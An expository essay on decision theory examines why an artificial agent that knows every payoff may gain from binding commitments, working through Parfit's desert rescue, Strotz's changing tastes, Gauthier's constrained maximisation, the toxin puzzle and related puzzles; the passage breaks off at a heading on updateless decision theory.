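# How artificial agents can keep commitments when all payoffs are known

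## Why an agent that knows every payoff may still break its word

In the theory of rational choice, a commitment is a decision about a later act, meant to hold even if another act looks better when the time comes. People commit themselves when they promise, sign contracts or swear off drink, and a computer program can do something similar by fixing today what it will do tomorrow. An agent that knows exactly what every outcome is worth to it can work out its best move whenever a choice comes up. For some kinds of problem, this provably makes commitments pointless, because deciding earlier adds only the risk of a worse decision. In others, an agent that works out its best move every time can foresee that it will end up much worse off than an agent that keeps its word.

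Two economists began studying this problem in the mid-1950s, apparently without knowing of each other's work. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied negotiators and argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether one person with a spending plan would stick to it if free to reconsider.

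### Trees, policies and backward induction

A decision tree is the standard way to represent a problem with several choices in a row. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes its parts: choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; chance nodes, where the branch depends on chance, with known probabilities; and final outcomes, where the branches end. A policy specifies what the agent would do at every choice node it could meet, including the ones it never reaches. Payoffs are fully known when the agent knows how much every outcome is worth to it. The agent must also know how likely chance events are, but not how they will turn out.

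Backward induction solves such a tree from its last choices to its first. Write V for the value of a node. At an outcome, V is simply what the outcome is worth. At a choice node,

V(node) = the maximum of V over the node's successors,

and at a chance node V is the average of the successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. The agent fills in the values next to the outcomes, then the values one step back, and so on to the root. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, wrote the same recursion for a process with N stages as f_N(p) = max over k of f_{N−1}(T_k(p)), where p is the present state and T_k(p) is the state to which decision k leads. His point was a practical one. To act well now, an agent needs a rule that gives the right decision for the current state, and it never needs to carry around the whole list of decisions still to come.

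An agent that follows this recipe at every choice, and gives its earlier plans no weight, is a re-optimising agent. This is a common way to model agents. Tarsney notes that expected-utility maximisation is the usual assumption about rational agents in machine learning and AI safety. He describes the maximiser as choosing from a fixed ranking of subtrees without regard to its own past choices, and a promise is one of those choices.

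### The rescue

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he was home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

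Suppose an artificial agent, instead of the man, is stranded in the desert. A driver will take it to town only if he correctly predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Staying in the desert is worth 0 to the agent, rescue with payment is worth 900, and rescue without payment is worth 1,000. The agent knows all three figures, and the driver knows how the agent chooses.

Backward induction starts at the end of the tree. In town, the agent can pay the driver, for a payoff of 900, or walk away, for a payoff of 1,000. The ride is over and can't be undone, so a re-optimising agent walks away. At the roadside, the driver works out that the agent won't pay him, so he drives on and the agent gets 0.

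The agent has not miscalculated. It prefers 1,000 to 900, and it compared its options correctly at the only choice it would have had. The game tree includes the 1,000 outcome, but no policy reaches it against a driver who predicts correctly. An agent that would pay gets 900 and one that would not gets 0, so the power to commit is worth 900 − 0 = 900 to the agent. If a binding arrangement reduced its payoff by 300, the agent would still gain 600 by making it.

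Parfit argues that the agent cannot simply decide, there in the desert, to pay. A man who knows that he never does what is worse for him also knows that he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can sincerely decide to pay, he was wrong about what kind of agent he is. This argument seems right for an agent that re-optimises at every step, but it leaves open whether an agent has to do so. Some philosophers defend resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan that looked best when it was adopted, even if departing from it would now have a higher payoff. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a decision rule that they say does well in the desert without the agent binding itself beforehand.

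### When a commitment is worth nothing

Commitment is valuable in the rescue, but not in general. Suppose a single agent faces a finite decision tree. Its preferences are complete and do not change, its calculations use no resources, and nobody responds to what they expect it to do. The power to commit is then worth nothing, because by Bellman's principle of optimality, whatever remains of an optimal policy after the first decision must itself be optimal from the state that decision produced.

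The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. At an outcome there is nothing to choose, so re-optimising and commitment give the same result. Suppose that for every node with fewer than n steps left, V is the most that any policy can achieve from there, and that a re-optimising agent achieves it. At a choice node with n steps left, any policy takes some branch and can then collect at most the V of the node it reaches, so no policy can beat the largest V among the successors. Mixing branches at random does not help, because it gives an average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest. A re-optimising agent takes the branch with the largest V and, by the supposition, collects that amount. At a chance node with n steps left, a policy's value is the weighted average of its values in the subtrees. No policy can get more than V in any subtree, and because the choices in one subtree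 do not affect the others, the re-optimising agent reaches the maximum in all of them. The claim therefore holds for n steps and, by induction, for the root. An agent that binds itself at the root to the best policy in the whole tree gets V(root), the same as an agent that never binds itself.

In the rescue case, backward induction fails at the chance-node step. The driver's decision looks like a chance event to the agent, but its probability depends on the agent's policy. It is 1 if the policy is to pay in town and 0 if the policy is to refuse. What the agent would do at a later node changes the odds of reaching that node, so the value of a subtree no longer depends only on what is inside it. Backward induction compares 1,000 for refusing with 900 for paying, which is the right comparison for an agent already in town. When whole policies are compared, paying yields 900 and refusing yields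 0.

### Where the value comes from

Each assumption in the proof marks a way for commitment to become worth something.

- **Others respond to what they expect of the agent.** The driver does this, and so does anyone who decides whether to lend, hire or attack by forecasting what the agent will do afterwards.
- **The agent's tastes change.** A plan that is best by today's preferences may not be best by next year's, so today's agent has a reason to tie the hands of next year's, which is the case that Strotz modelled.
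- **The choices never end.** If an agent may stop on any day n and collect 1 − 1/n, but gets nothing if it never stops, then waiting one more day always looks better and a re-optimising agent waits for ever, while one bound to stop on day 100 collects 0.99.
- **Its preferences are incomplete or cyclic.** An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap around the circle and finish with what it had at the start, minus the fees; an agent that cannot rank B against either A or a slightly worse version of A may swap A for B and then B for the worse version.
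- **Thinking is costly.** Twenty successive choices between two options already make over a million sequences, and an agent that reopens the whole question at each stage pays for the calculation again and again.

These reasons do not all matter equally for artificial agents. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that training would eliminate agents with incomplete or cyclic preferences by punishing the sure losses those preferences can cause. If he is right, such preferences could survive in quite capable systems, and commitments would be useful there.

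The essay *Precommitments* illustrates the effort of thinking with two diners who hold the same view of factory farming. Mary judges every dish on its merits, so she has to ask who supplies the restaurant, how the supplier treats its animals and whether her order will affect what the restaurant buys next. Jane eats no animal products, so she only has to ask what is in the food, though she sometimes forgoes a meal that would have done no harm. The essay also argues that Mary's method tempts her to make exceptions in her own favour. That may well be true of people, but it is a different reason for commitment because it assumes a biased reasoner. Thinking could take a lot of effort even for an unbiased agent.

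The sharpest dispute concerns endless series of choices. Bellman warned that in an infinite process one must first show that the maximum is attained. In the stopping example it is not, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes but never reach it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes a family of such cases, in which plausible principles seem to approve each choice but the whole series ends badly, although the agent's preferences show no obvious defect. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend standard decision theory, arguing that if a rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject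 it.

Applied to the rescue, the defence would be that the man is left in the desert because he has no way to bind himself, not because of how he reasons. Parfit takes a similar view of the self-interest theory, which holds that each person should aim for his own life to go as well as possible. The theory implies that the stranded man should become trustworthy if he can, even though it also implies that paying later is irrational. Parfit does not think the theory therefore fails in its own terms, since the bad result comes from a disposition that, according to the theory, the man should get rid of. The question of blame matters less to someone building an agent than to a philosopher, because an agent with neither a way to bind itself nor a different decision rule gets 0 whatever the answer.

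### Commitment, device and disposition

Discussions of the rescue often fail to distinguish the agent's commitment, the payoffs in town, and the driver's beliefs. The agent may commit in the desert by choosing to pay later, but that choice doesn't change the payoffs or, by itself, what the driver believes.

A commitment device is an outside arrangement that enforces the commitment. Suppose the agent has left a deposit of 200 with a third party, who keeps the money if the agent does not pay. Refusing in town is now worth 800 and paying is still worth 900, so even a re-optimising agent pays. Any deposit above 100 would have the same effect. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. At any higher price, the house would now cost him over $21,000 in total. If the seller can see the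 bet, he has to choose between accepting $16,000 and losing the sale. A device that the other side does not know about only reduces the flexibility of the person who sets it up.

Commitments of this kind can also be undone by paying the third party. Schelling points out that the seller could get the buyer released this way for a modest sum. Similarly, the agent could reach town and offer the holder of its deposit 50 to return the rest. Both would gain at the driver's expense, since the agent would end with 950 and the holder with 50 instead of nothing. A driver who foresees that deal drives on. A contract that lets the driver himself sue is more reliable, because only he can release the agent, and he would lose by doing so. Schelling calls the right to be sued the power to make a promise. Sometimes no such power exists. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who is entirely willing to keep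 quiet afterwards, yet they may have no way to guarantee that silence.

A disposition that others can detect is a separate case. Parfit's stranded man has no bank, court or witness to hold him to a promise to pay the driver. He would have been saved if he were the kind of person who pays and the driver could see it in his face. Such a disposition need not come from an earlier choice, since an agent could have been built with it. It helps here only if the driver can detect it, because a driver who cannot tell honest agents from dishonest ones may leave both in the desert.

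Detection need not be perfect. *Precommitments* uses the philosopher David Gauthier's word "translucent" to describe people whose readiness to cooperate can be judged better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Suppose the driver reads any agent correctly with probability q. An agent disposed to pay then expects 900q, and one disposed to refuse expects 1,000(1 − q). With these payoffs, paying has the higher expected value once q exceeds 10/19, or about 53 per cent, which is only slightly better than chance. *Precommitments* also suggests that software could be more transparent than people, because a program is in principle easier to inspect than a brain. For a trained neural network, that depends on how well anyone can infer its dispositions from its internal workings.

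## Philosophical arguments for holding to an adopted plan

The stranded agent would benefit from being the kind of agent that pays, but that doesn't settle how it should choose once it is in town. The literature on choice over time distinguishes three rules, each simple enough to program.

- Naive choice: at every choice, rank all the plans still open by present preferences and take the first step of the best one. Store nothing.
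- Sophisticated choice: use backward induction, but predict each later pick from the preferences the agent will have by then. Treating those picks as fixed, take the option that leads to the best result by present preferences.
- Resolute choice: at the first choice, find the best plan by present preferences and store it. At every later choice, look up the plan and do what it prescribes.

Naive and sophisticated agents both re-optimise at each decision, giving no weight to an earlier plan. The naive agent assumes it will carry out whatever plan it now likes best, while the sophisticated agent correctly forecasts its later choices and plans around them. In a finite decision tree, both rules do as well as holding to an adopted plan if preferences never change and nobody reacts to forecasts of the agent's behaviour.

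### Changing tastes

Strotz studied an agent whose preferences change simply because time passes. Suppose an agent values a reward in full on the day it arrives and at half on any earlier day. It can have 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today the 6 counts as 3 and the 10 as 5, so the agent prefers to wait. Tomorrow the 6 will count in full and the 10 will still count as 5, so the agent will prefer the 6.

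The naive agent plans to wait, but changes its mind tomorrow and takes the 6. The sophisticated agent predicts this but cannot prevent it, so it also takes the 6, which is worth 3 by today's preferences. The resolute agent waits and gets the 10, worth 5 today. A commitment device that removed the option of taking the 6 would therefore be worth 5 − 3 = 2 today, and the sophisticated agent would pay up to that amount for it. The naive agent would pay nothing, because it expects to wait anyway. A deposit larger than 1 would also work if the agent forfeited it immediately on taking the 6.

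The naive and sophisticated agents choose differently if there is a third option, to take 4 today and give up both later rewards. The naive agent turns down the 4 because it expects something worth 5, but it ends up with something worth 3. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so it takes the 4. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually follow.

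The table shows what each rule achieves, valued by the agent's preferences at the start.

| Problem | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tomorrow, or 10 the day after | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The same, or 4 today | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The rescue | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the rescue, the naive agent may sincerely plan to pay, but the driver predicts that it won't pay once it is in town and leaves it behind. The resolute agent gets its 900 only if the driver can tell that it is resolute.

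Strotz's problem depends on how the agent discounts. If the agent halved a reward's value for each day of delay, it would value the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 2.5 today, and it would prefer the 6 on both days. Discounting by a constant proportion per day never causes this kind of reversal, so a designer who controls how an agent discounts can remove this reason for commitment. The rescue case is harder to remove by design, because the agent's preferences in it never change.

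### McClennen's defence of resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen spent much of his career arguing that a resolute agent can be rational in passing up something it could have at the moment of acting, most fully in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to Chrisoula Andreou's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he and David Gauthier both hold that a rational agent acts on whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best. Deliberating by always picking the act that looks best at the time serves the agent badly in cases like the rescue.

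As Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen also defends keeping to the plan from the agent's standpoint both when it plans and when it acts, because conflict with oneself over time uses up resources that matter at both times. Suppose that the agent in Strotz's problem can buy a device that forces it to wait, for a fee of 1 payable tomorrow. The device yields 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 by today's preferences and 5 − 1 = 4 by tomorrow's. Waiting out of resolve yields 5 by either day's preferences, so it is better than buying the device.

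That does not show that the agent should wait. Tomorrow it will rank taking the 6 above both, and if it has relied on resolve, there will be no device to stop it. The argument works tomorrow only if the agent accepts that, without resolve, it would have bought the device. McClennen's argument is stronger in the rescue case. Once in town, the agent prefers being rescued and paying, which is worth 900, to never being picked up, which is worth 0. It had the same preference in the desert, so keeping the plan does not require it to favor earlier tastes over its present ones.

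McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, denies that the resolute agent acts against its own preferences. He holds that a rational agent's preferences among acts can depend on the plan they belong to. In town, then, the resolute agent prefers to pay, although it would prefer 1,000 to 900 if it considered the two outcomes in isolation. This description is coherent but does little to persuade anyone who doubts that plans should count. The payoffs are still 1,000 and 900, and the program still needs a step that makes it choose the 900.

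Piper argues that McClennen's idea goes further than he allows. Once resolute choice no longer depends on maximising utility, an agent can ask what it would have resolved to do if it had considered the matter earlier, even when it made no resolution. Later writers made this step explicit in their decision rules for choosing policies.

### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier began with cooperation between people, for which the standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In Andreou's version in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, two bank robbers each get two years in prison if both keep quiet and eleven years if both inform. If only one informs, he gets one year and the other gets twelve. Informing shortens each robber's sentence by a year whatever the other does, but both do far better if neither informs than if both do.

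*Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) compares two dispositions an agent could have in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest payoff, so he informs. A constrained maximiser keeps quiet if he expects the other to do the same, and otherwise informs. McClennen argues that constraint gives an agent more opportunities, because others let a constrained maximiser into arrangements from which they exclude a straightforward one. He adds that in a repeated game of known length, both may return cooperation for cooperation in the early rounds, but only a constrained maximiser will cooperate in the last round with someone he believes to be like himself.

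If everyone could read everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and never fall victim to anyone. Gauthier thought this too generous an assumption, so he asked how good their recognition has to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them takes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and gets exploited. In all other meetings both sides inform. Write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. A constrained maximiser then expects

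P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S),

and a straightforward maximiser expects

P + rq(T − P).

Constraint pays when the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

For the bank robbers, counting each year in prison as −1, the right-hand side is 10/9 + (1 − r)/(9r). So p must be about 1.2 times q if half the population is constrained, and about twelve times q if only one person in a hundred is. The required ratio also depends on the payoffs. With values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, p must be more than three times q even when half the population is constrained.

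In the rescue, only the driver had to detect anything, and he did not need to be very good at it. A constrained maximiser has to be readable and also has to read others, and it loses something each time it mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one. Constrained maximisation therefore has a good expected payoff in some populations and a bad one in others, and the first few cooperators among many exploiters have little reason to adopt it.

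The condition concerns which disposition to have, and does not show that every act that follows from a good disposition is rational. Parfit (2001) describes a case in which that further claim seems absurd. You keep threatening to set off bombs to make me your slave, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats. I have good reason to expect this disposition to serve me well. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, it is rational for me to keep the coconut and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later gave it up. On Gauthier's revised view, it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

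### The revised test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) turns the revised view into a procedure. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each does better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crops ripen first will get help only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will help in return. He is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his own crops are in, helping his neighbour would take effort and bring him no benefit.

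Faced with such a choice, the agent first checks whether it did anything earlier that it could not have done while intending one of the acts now open to it. Giving a sincere assurance is an example, since nobody can sincerely assure a neighbour of help while intending to withhold it. If there is no such earlier act, the agent simply does what is best from now on. If there is one, it works out two figures:

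- A is the most it can now expect if it keeps to the commitment.
- B is what it would have expected had it made no commitment of that kind at all.

If A is at least as large as B, the agent keeps the commitment. Otherwise it drops the commitment from consideration and does whatever is now best.

In the rescue, A is 900 and B is 0, so the agent pays. It would also pay if it had offered the driver 400 when 100 would have been enough, because A would then be 600, which is still more than 0. Gauthier chose B with such cases in mind. If an agent kept only the promises that turned out to be the best it could have made, nobody could rely on its offers, because it might later decide that it had offered too much. Some promises fail the test. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise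 nothing, so he may stay at home.

The argument for honouring an assurance does not extend to carrying out a failed threat, because an assurance has already brought its benefit by the time it must be honoured, while a failed threat has brought none. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The first plans to stop, knowing that the second needs the lane badly enough to maintain it alone. The second threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he will have no usable lane. Had he never made the threat, he would have had the lane and all the work, which he prefers. He therefore should not carry out the threat, and since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make it.

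An agent may still be able to make credible threats as part of a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose the policy has earned the firm 50 so far and retaliating today would cost it 20. The firm would still be 30 better off than with no policy, so it retaliates. Gauthier rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose the agent more than the whole policy could ever gain.

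The same exemption applies to a threat-ignorer, so the revised view does not require the agent to die rather than hand over a coconut. But an opponent who knows the payoffs and knows that the agent follows this test can work out how large a threat must be to make the agent give in.

Gauthier's test also helps Strotz's agent less than one might expect. Tomorrow the agent will value waiting (A) at 5 and what it would have had without a plan (B) at 6, so it will abandon the plan. By today's preferences, A is 5 and B is 3, so it would keep the plan. Gauthier compares A and B at the time of action and sets aside changes in values. His test therefore protects commitments to other people much better than it protects an agent from its own changing tastes.

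### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is the best-known case of benefiting from an intention without benefiting from acting on it. In Gauthier's version, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in an agent's account at midnight if he believes the agent then intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and the agent keeps the money whether or not it drinks the toxin.

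If the money is worth 1,000 to the agent and the illness costs 100, the payoffs match those in the rescue case. Getting the money and drinking the toxin gives 900, getting the money without drinking gives 1,000, and doing neither gives 0. A sophisticated agent knows that it will leave the toxin alone in the morning, so it cannot intend to drink it and gets 0. A resolute agent adopts the plan, gets the money, drinks the toxin and ends with 900. It should drink under the revised test, because 900 is more than 0.

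The naive agent does surprisingly well in the toxin puzzle, with a payoff of 1,000. It cannot adopt a plan to intend to drink and then not drink, so the best plan it can adopt is to drink. It sincerely intends to drink because it wrongly expects to follow this plan. It gets the money at midnight, then reconsiders at eight and pours the toxin away. The same agent gets 0 in the rescue because the driver predicts what it will do, whereas the scholar pays for what it intends. If the agent were a machine, the scholar would read the plan in its memory, and the driver would read the code that will decide whether to follow that plan. The agent gets the 1,000 only because it falsely believes it will drink, so an agent that knows its own decision rule cannot get it this way.

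Most of the dispute concerns the resolute agent. Once the money is in the account, drinking the toxin only causes a day's illness, and Kavka concluded that a rational person would not drink. Gauthier replies by imagining that the agent could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into its mouth at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of intention, a million dollars would be worth the miserable night as well as the day of illness. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink is a better means, because it secures the same million without the night on the couch.

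His opponent can accept all of this and still deny that drinking is rational. On this view, making up one's mind to drink would be worthwhile, but one cannot do it. At this point the two sides mostly state which conclusions they find absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no widespread agreement that drinking is rational, and notes that some philosophers count it against McClennen and Gauthier that their theories say it is.

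### Cases with nobody to convince

Re-optimising also ruins the agent in two well-known puzzles that involve no mind-reading drivers or scholars, only the agent's own later choices.

In Satan's apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. She most wants to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she does better to take piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, she can add piece 1 and still stay, and if she takes infinitely many others, she must leave anyway. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all.

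If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Taking every piece is worse than taking none, so she is not required to take them all just because each one is worth taking. No set is best, because she could always add one more piece to a finite set, but she can do very well by taking a large finite number.

Arntzenius and colleagues think that if she decides about one piece at a time, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself. If she cannot, and is certain that her present choice will not influence her later ones, they argue that she is rationally required to take every piece. Declaring that she will stop after a million pieces does not help, because when she reaches the next one she will have compelling reason to take it. They compare her to an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others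 do, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

Sophisticated choice cannot be applied here, because backward induction needs a last choice to start from and there is none. The naive agent can never find a best plan, and if it instead takes whatever improves on its present position, it takes everything. The resolute agent has no best plan to adopt either, but if it will settle for a good one, it can take a million pieces and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues would object that it still faces the choice of whether to take the next piece. But they count the ability to become someone who follows a plan without reflection as a way of binding oneself, and they recommend using it where it exists. An artificial agent's designer largely determines whether the agent has that ability.

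The binding must be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that even a tiny fixed chance of lapsing at each step defeats the plan. Suppose Eve has decided to stop but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each further piece. With infinitely many pieces to come, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. If the chance halved with each piece, she would almost certainly lapse only finitely often and could stay in the Garden.

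In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Warren Quinn's self-torturer case (1993), a man wears a device that passes a current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest causes excruciating pain. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings, because it brings money and feels no different, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. A naive agent with these preferences moves up every week and, after 1,000 steps, has $10 million and a life of agony.

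Foresight helps the self-torturer, but where a sophisticated agent stops depends on the length of the dial, even though it has no intention of reaching the top. Suppose that refusing to move up ends the offers, and that the agent prefers the higher of two settings when they are less than 300 apart and the lower one otherwise. If the dial goes up to 1,000, the agent can work backwards from the top. From any setting above 700 it would go all the way to 1,000, but at 700 it would stop, since it prefers 700 to 1,000. From 401 to 699 it would go on to 700, and at 400 it would stop. The next stopping point down is 100, so an agent starting at 0 stops at 100 with $1 million. If the dial went up to 1,200, the stopping points would be 900, 600, 300 and 0, and the agent would never accept the first payment.

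A resolute agent can hold to a sensible setting, but it must first choose one. Its preferences do not determine a best setting, because for each setting there is another that it prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou proposes that a rational agent must also respect its appraisals of outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable. These appraisals can distinguish between outcomes even when the agent's pairwise preferences among them form a loop. The agent can then aim for a setting in the acceptable range and hold to it.

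Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They treat avoiding great pain as a vague project, like writing a good book, which no single moment completes or ruins. Someone who browses the web instead of finishing a memo loses nothing by browsing for one more second, but must stop at some point. On their account, because the self-torturer has such a project, he may do something other than what would be best at that moment, and he must do so often enough to avoid great pain. He need not have chosen a particular stopping point beforehand.

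That seems right about many human projects, and it weakens the claim that only resolute agents can avoid such traps. A program could follow their advice without storing a plan, for example by stopping with a 5 per cent chance at each setting in the acceptable range. Over 100 such settings, the chance that it never stopped would be less than 1 per cent. It would still pass up an available improvement when it stopped, so it would not be a re-optimising agent.

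### Objections at the moment of action

Defenders of resolute choice must explain why an agent should carry out its plan when doing so no longer benefits it. Parfit holds that carrying out the plan is still irrational, even if it is rational to become an agent that does so. Gauthier thinks this position relies on a false comparison with belief. A belief is true or false however the believer arrived at it, so a good method of forming beliefs is one that tends to reach the truth. On his reading, Parfit assumes that acts have a similar independent standard, namely the best result from now on. Gauthier rejects this standard. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything that follows from having it, including the assurances it enables an agent to give, and then call an act rational if it comes from the best way of deliberating.

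He admits that the objector's position contains no formal contradiction. Both sides would also build an agent that pays, so their disagreement can look merely verbal. But it could matter for an agent that can revise itself. If the agent regards its disposition to pay as a useful defect, then once it arrives in town it has a reason to remove that disposition before the driver asks for payment. An agent that shares Gauthier's view has no such reason, because it doesn't consider the disposition a defect.

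John Broome raised a different difficulty, which philosophers call bootstrapping. It seems implausible that an agent with no reason to do something could create one merely by deciding to do it. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, answers that we already accept this for promises. Promising to collect a friend from the airport gives the promiser a new reason to go, and a resolution can do the same for the person who makes it. Such reasons are not always decisive. The reason to go to the airport lapses if the flight is cancelled, and resolving to watch television when one ought to be working creates a reason too weak to make watching rational.

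In an agent with known payoffs, such a reason would have to be a number. If resolving to pay adds 150 to the value of paying, the agent will pay the driver 100, because 900 + 150 is more than 1,000. But if the driver wants 200, the agent will refuse, because 800 + 150 is less than 1,000, and the driver will leave it in the desert even though both would gain from the deal. A larger bonus would solve this problem but also make the agent carry out more of its foolish resolutions. Gauthier's test avoids the difficulty because it gives resolutions no weight of their own. The test is whether the agent is better off with the plan than without it, and a plan adopted on a whim usually fails.

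Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning has shaped much of the work on artificial planning agents, demands less of the agent at the moment of action. Under his no-regret condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a planner should take seriously how matters will look at the end of the plan, or at suitable stages along the way. Other things equal, it should not abandon a plan if it will regret having done so. The self-torturer will regret moving up every week, so he should stop where he planned to stop. Strotz's agent will probably wish, the day after tomorrow, that it had waited for the 10.

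In the toxin puzzle, however, Bratman's condition favours not drinking. An agent that pours the toxin away will be healthy and rich that evening, with nothing to regret. Likewise, an agent that leaves without paying the driver will have 1,000 and will not wish it had paid. The condition works well for temptation, but an agent that follows it would be left in the desert. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin. A designer who wants an agent to resist passing urges can use either approach, but one who wants others to be able to trust the agent needs something closer to Gauthier's.

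According to Sun, Richard Holton holds that a person may rationally follow through on a resolution, even if reconsidering it would change his judgement, provided that he does not reconsider. If he did reconsider and concluded that he should give in, appealing to the resolution would be bootstrapping. Sun suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the circumstances a resolution was meant to guard against should not prompt an agent to reconsider it. For example, a cliffhanger is no reason to break a resolution to watch only one episode, but learning that tomorrow's deadline has moved may be.

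A program can avoid reconsidering, which people find hard, by never calling its planning routine again. But even without reconsidering, an agent that knows all its payoffs knows what it gives up by paying, because it compared 1,000 with 900 when it adopted the plan in the desert. Holton's defence fits Strotz's agent better, since that agent would reach a different answer if it compared its options again. In the rescue, the agent's judgement that paying is part of the best available plan need never change, so it has no shift in judgement to guard against.

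### Plans made with full knowledge

Outside philosophical examples, people mostly give up plans because they learn something. Gauthier lists three good reasons for a change of mind: the agent was wrong about the situation when it gave the assurance, the situation when it has to act differs from what it reasonably expected, or its values have changed. An agent with fully known payoffs cannot appeal to the first two. If it also knows how its preferences will change, as the sophisticated agent does in Strotz's problem, it learns nothing new when they do.

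Chance events do not alter this, because a complete policy already specifies what to do after each possible result. If wind might blow away the hay a donkey is walking towards, the policy can include a release condition under which the donkey turns to the other bale. A donkey that turns for this reason is still following the plan.

Gauthier's revised test can still permit an agent to break a commitment that was worth making. In one of his examples, a farmer who gives his neighbour an unconditional assurance and keeps it has an 80 per cent chance of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, or 6.4 on average. Without an assurance he gets 5. An assurance that held only if chance was favourable would not persuade the neighbour to help, because he would get 8 on average for helping and 9 for not helping. But if chance is unfavourable, keeping the unconditional assurance leaves the farmer with 0, which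 is less than 5, so the test permits him to break it. Both farmers can foresee this, so he cannot sincerely give the assurance, and he loses the extra 1.4.

Gauthier's defence is that the farmer has learned that the commitment did not in fact benefit him. But the farmer always knew that this would happen one time in five, and he included it in the 6.4. Gauthier can justify such assurances by making them part of a policy that is beneficial overall, though this is little use to an agent that faces the problem only once. He accepts that no way of deliberating can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time. An agent with full knowledge that wants the 6.4 has to judge the plan as of when it adopted it, and then help its neighbour for a payoff of 0.

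## Decision theories that choose a policy instead of an act

An agent that follows a policy-choosing rule keeps judging a plan by how it looked at the outset, as Gauthier's farmer would have to do to gain from his assurance. The agent works out which complete policy has the highest expected payoff and does what that policy prescribes for its situation, whether or not it ever adopted a plan. The two best-known rules of this kind are updateless decision theory and functional decision theory. Both came from work on how a program should choose when others can predict its choices.

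### Causal decision theory in the rescue

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what causes what, x is everything the agent has observed, V is the payoff, and E is the expected value. The operation do(Act = a) sets the act to a and recalculates only what the act causes.

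In town, x includes the fact that the driver has already given the agent a lift. The driver made his prediction before the agent acts, so the act cannot affect it. Paying is worth 900 and refusing is worth 1,000, so the agent refuses. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the rest of the world, does no better, because once the agent knows it is in town, refusing is no longer evidence that the driver left it behind.

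### Updateless decision theory

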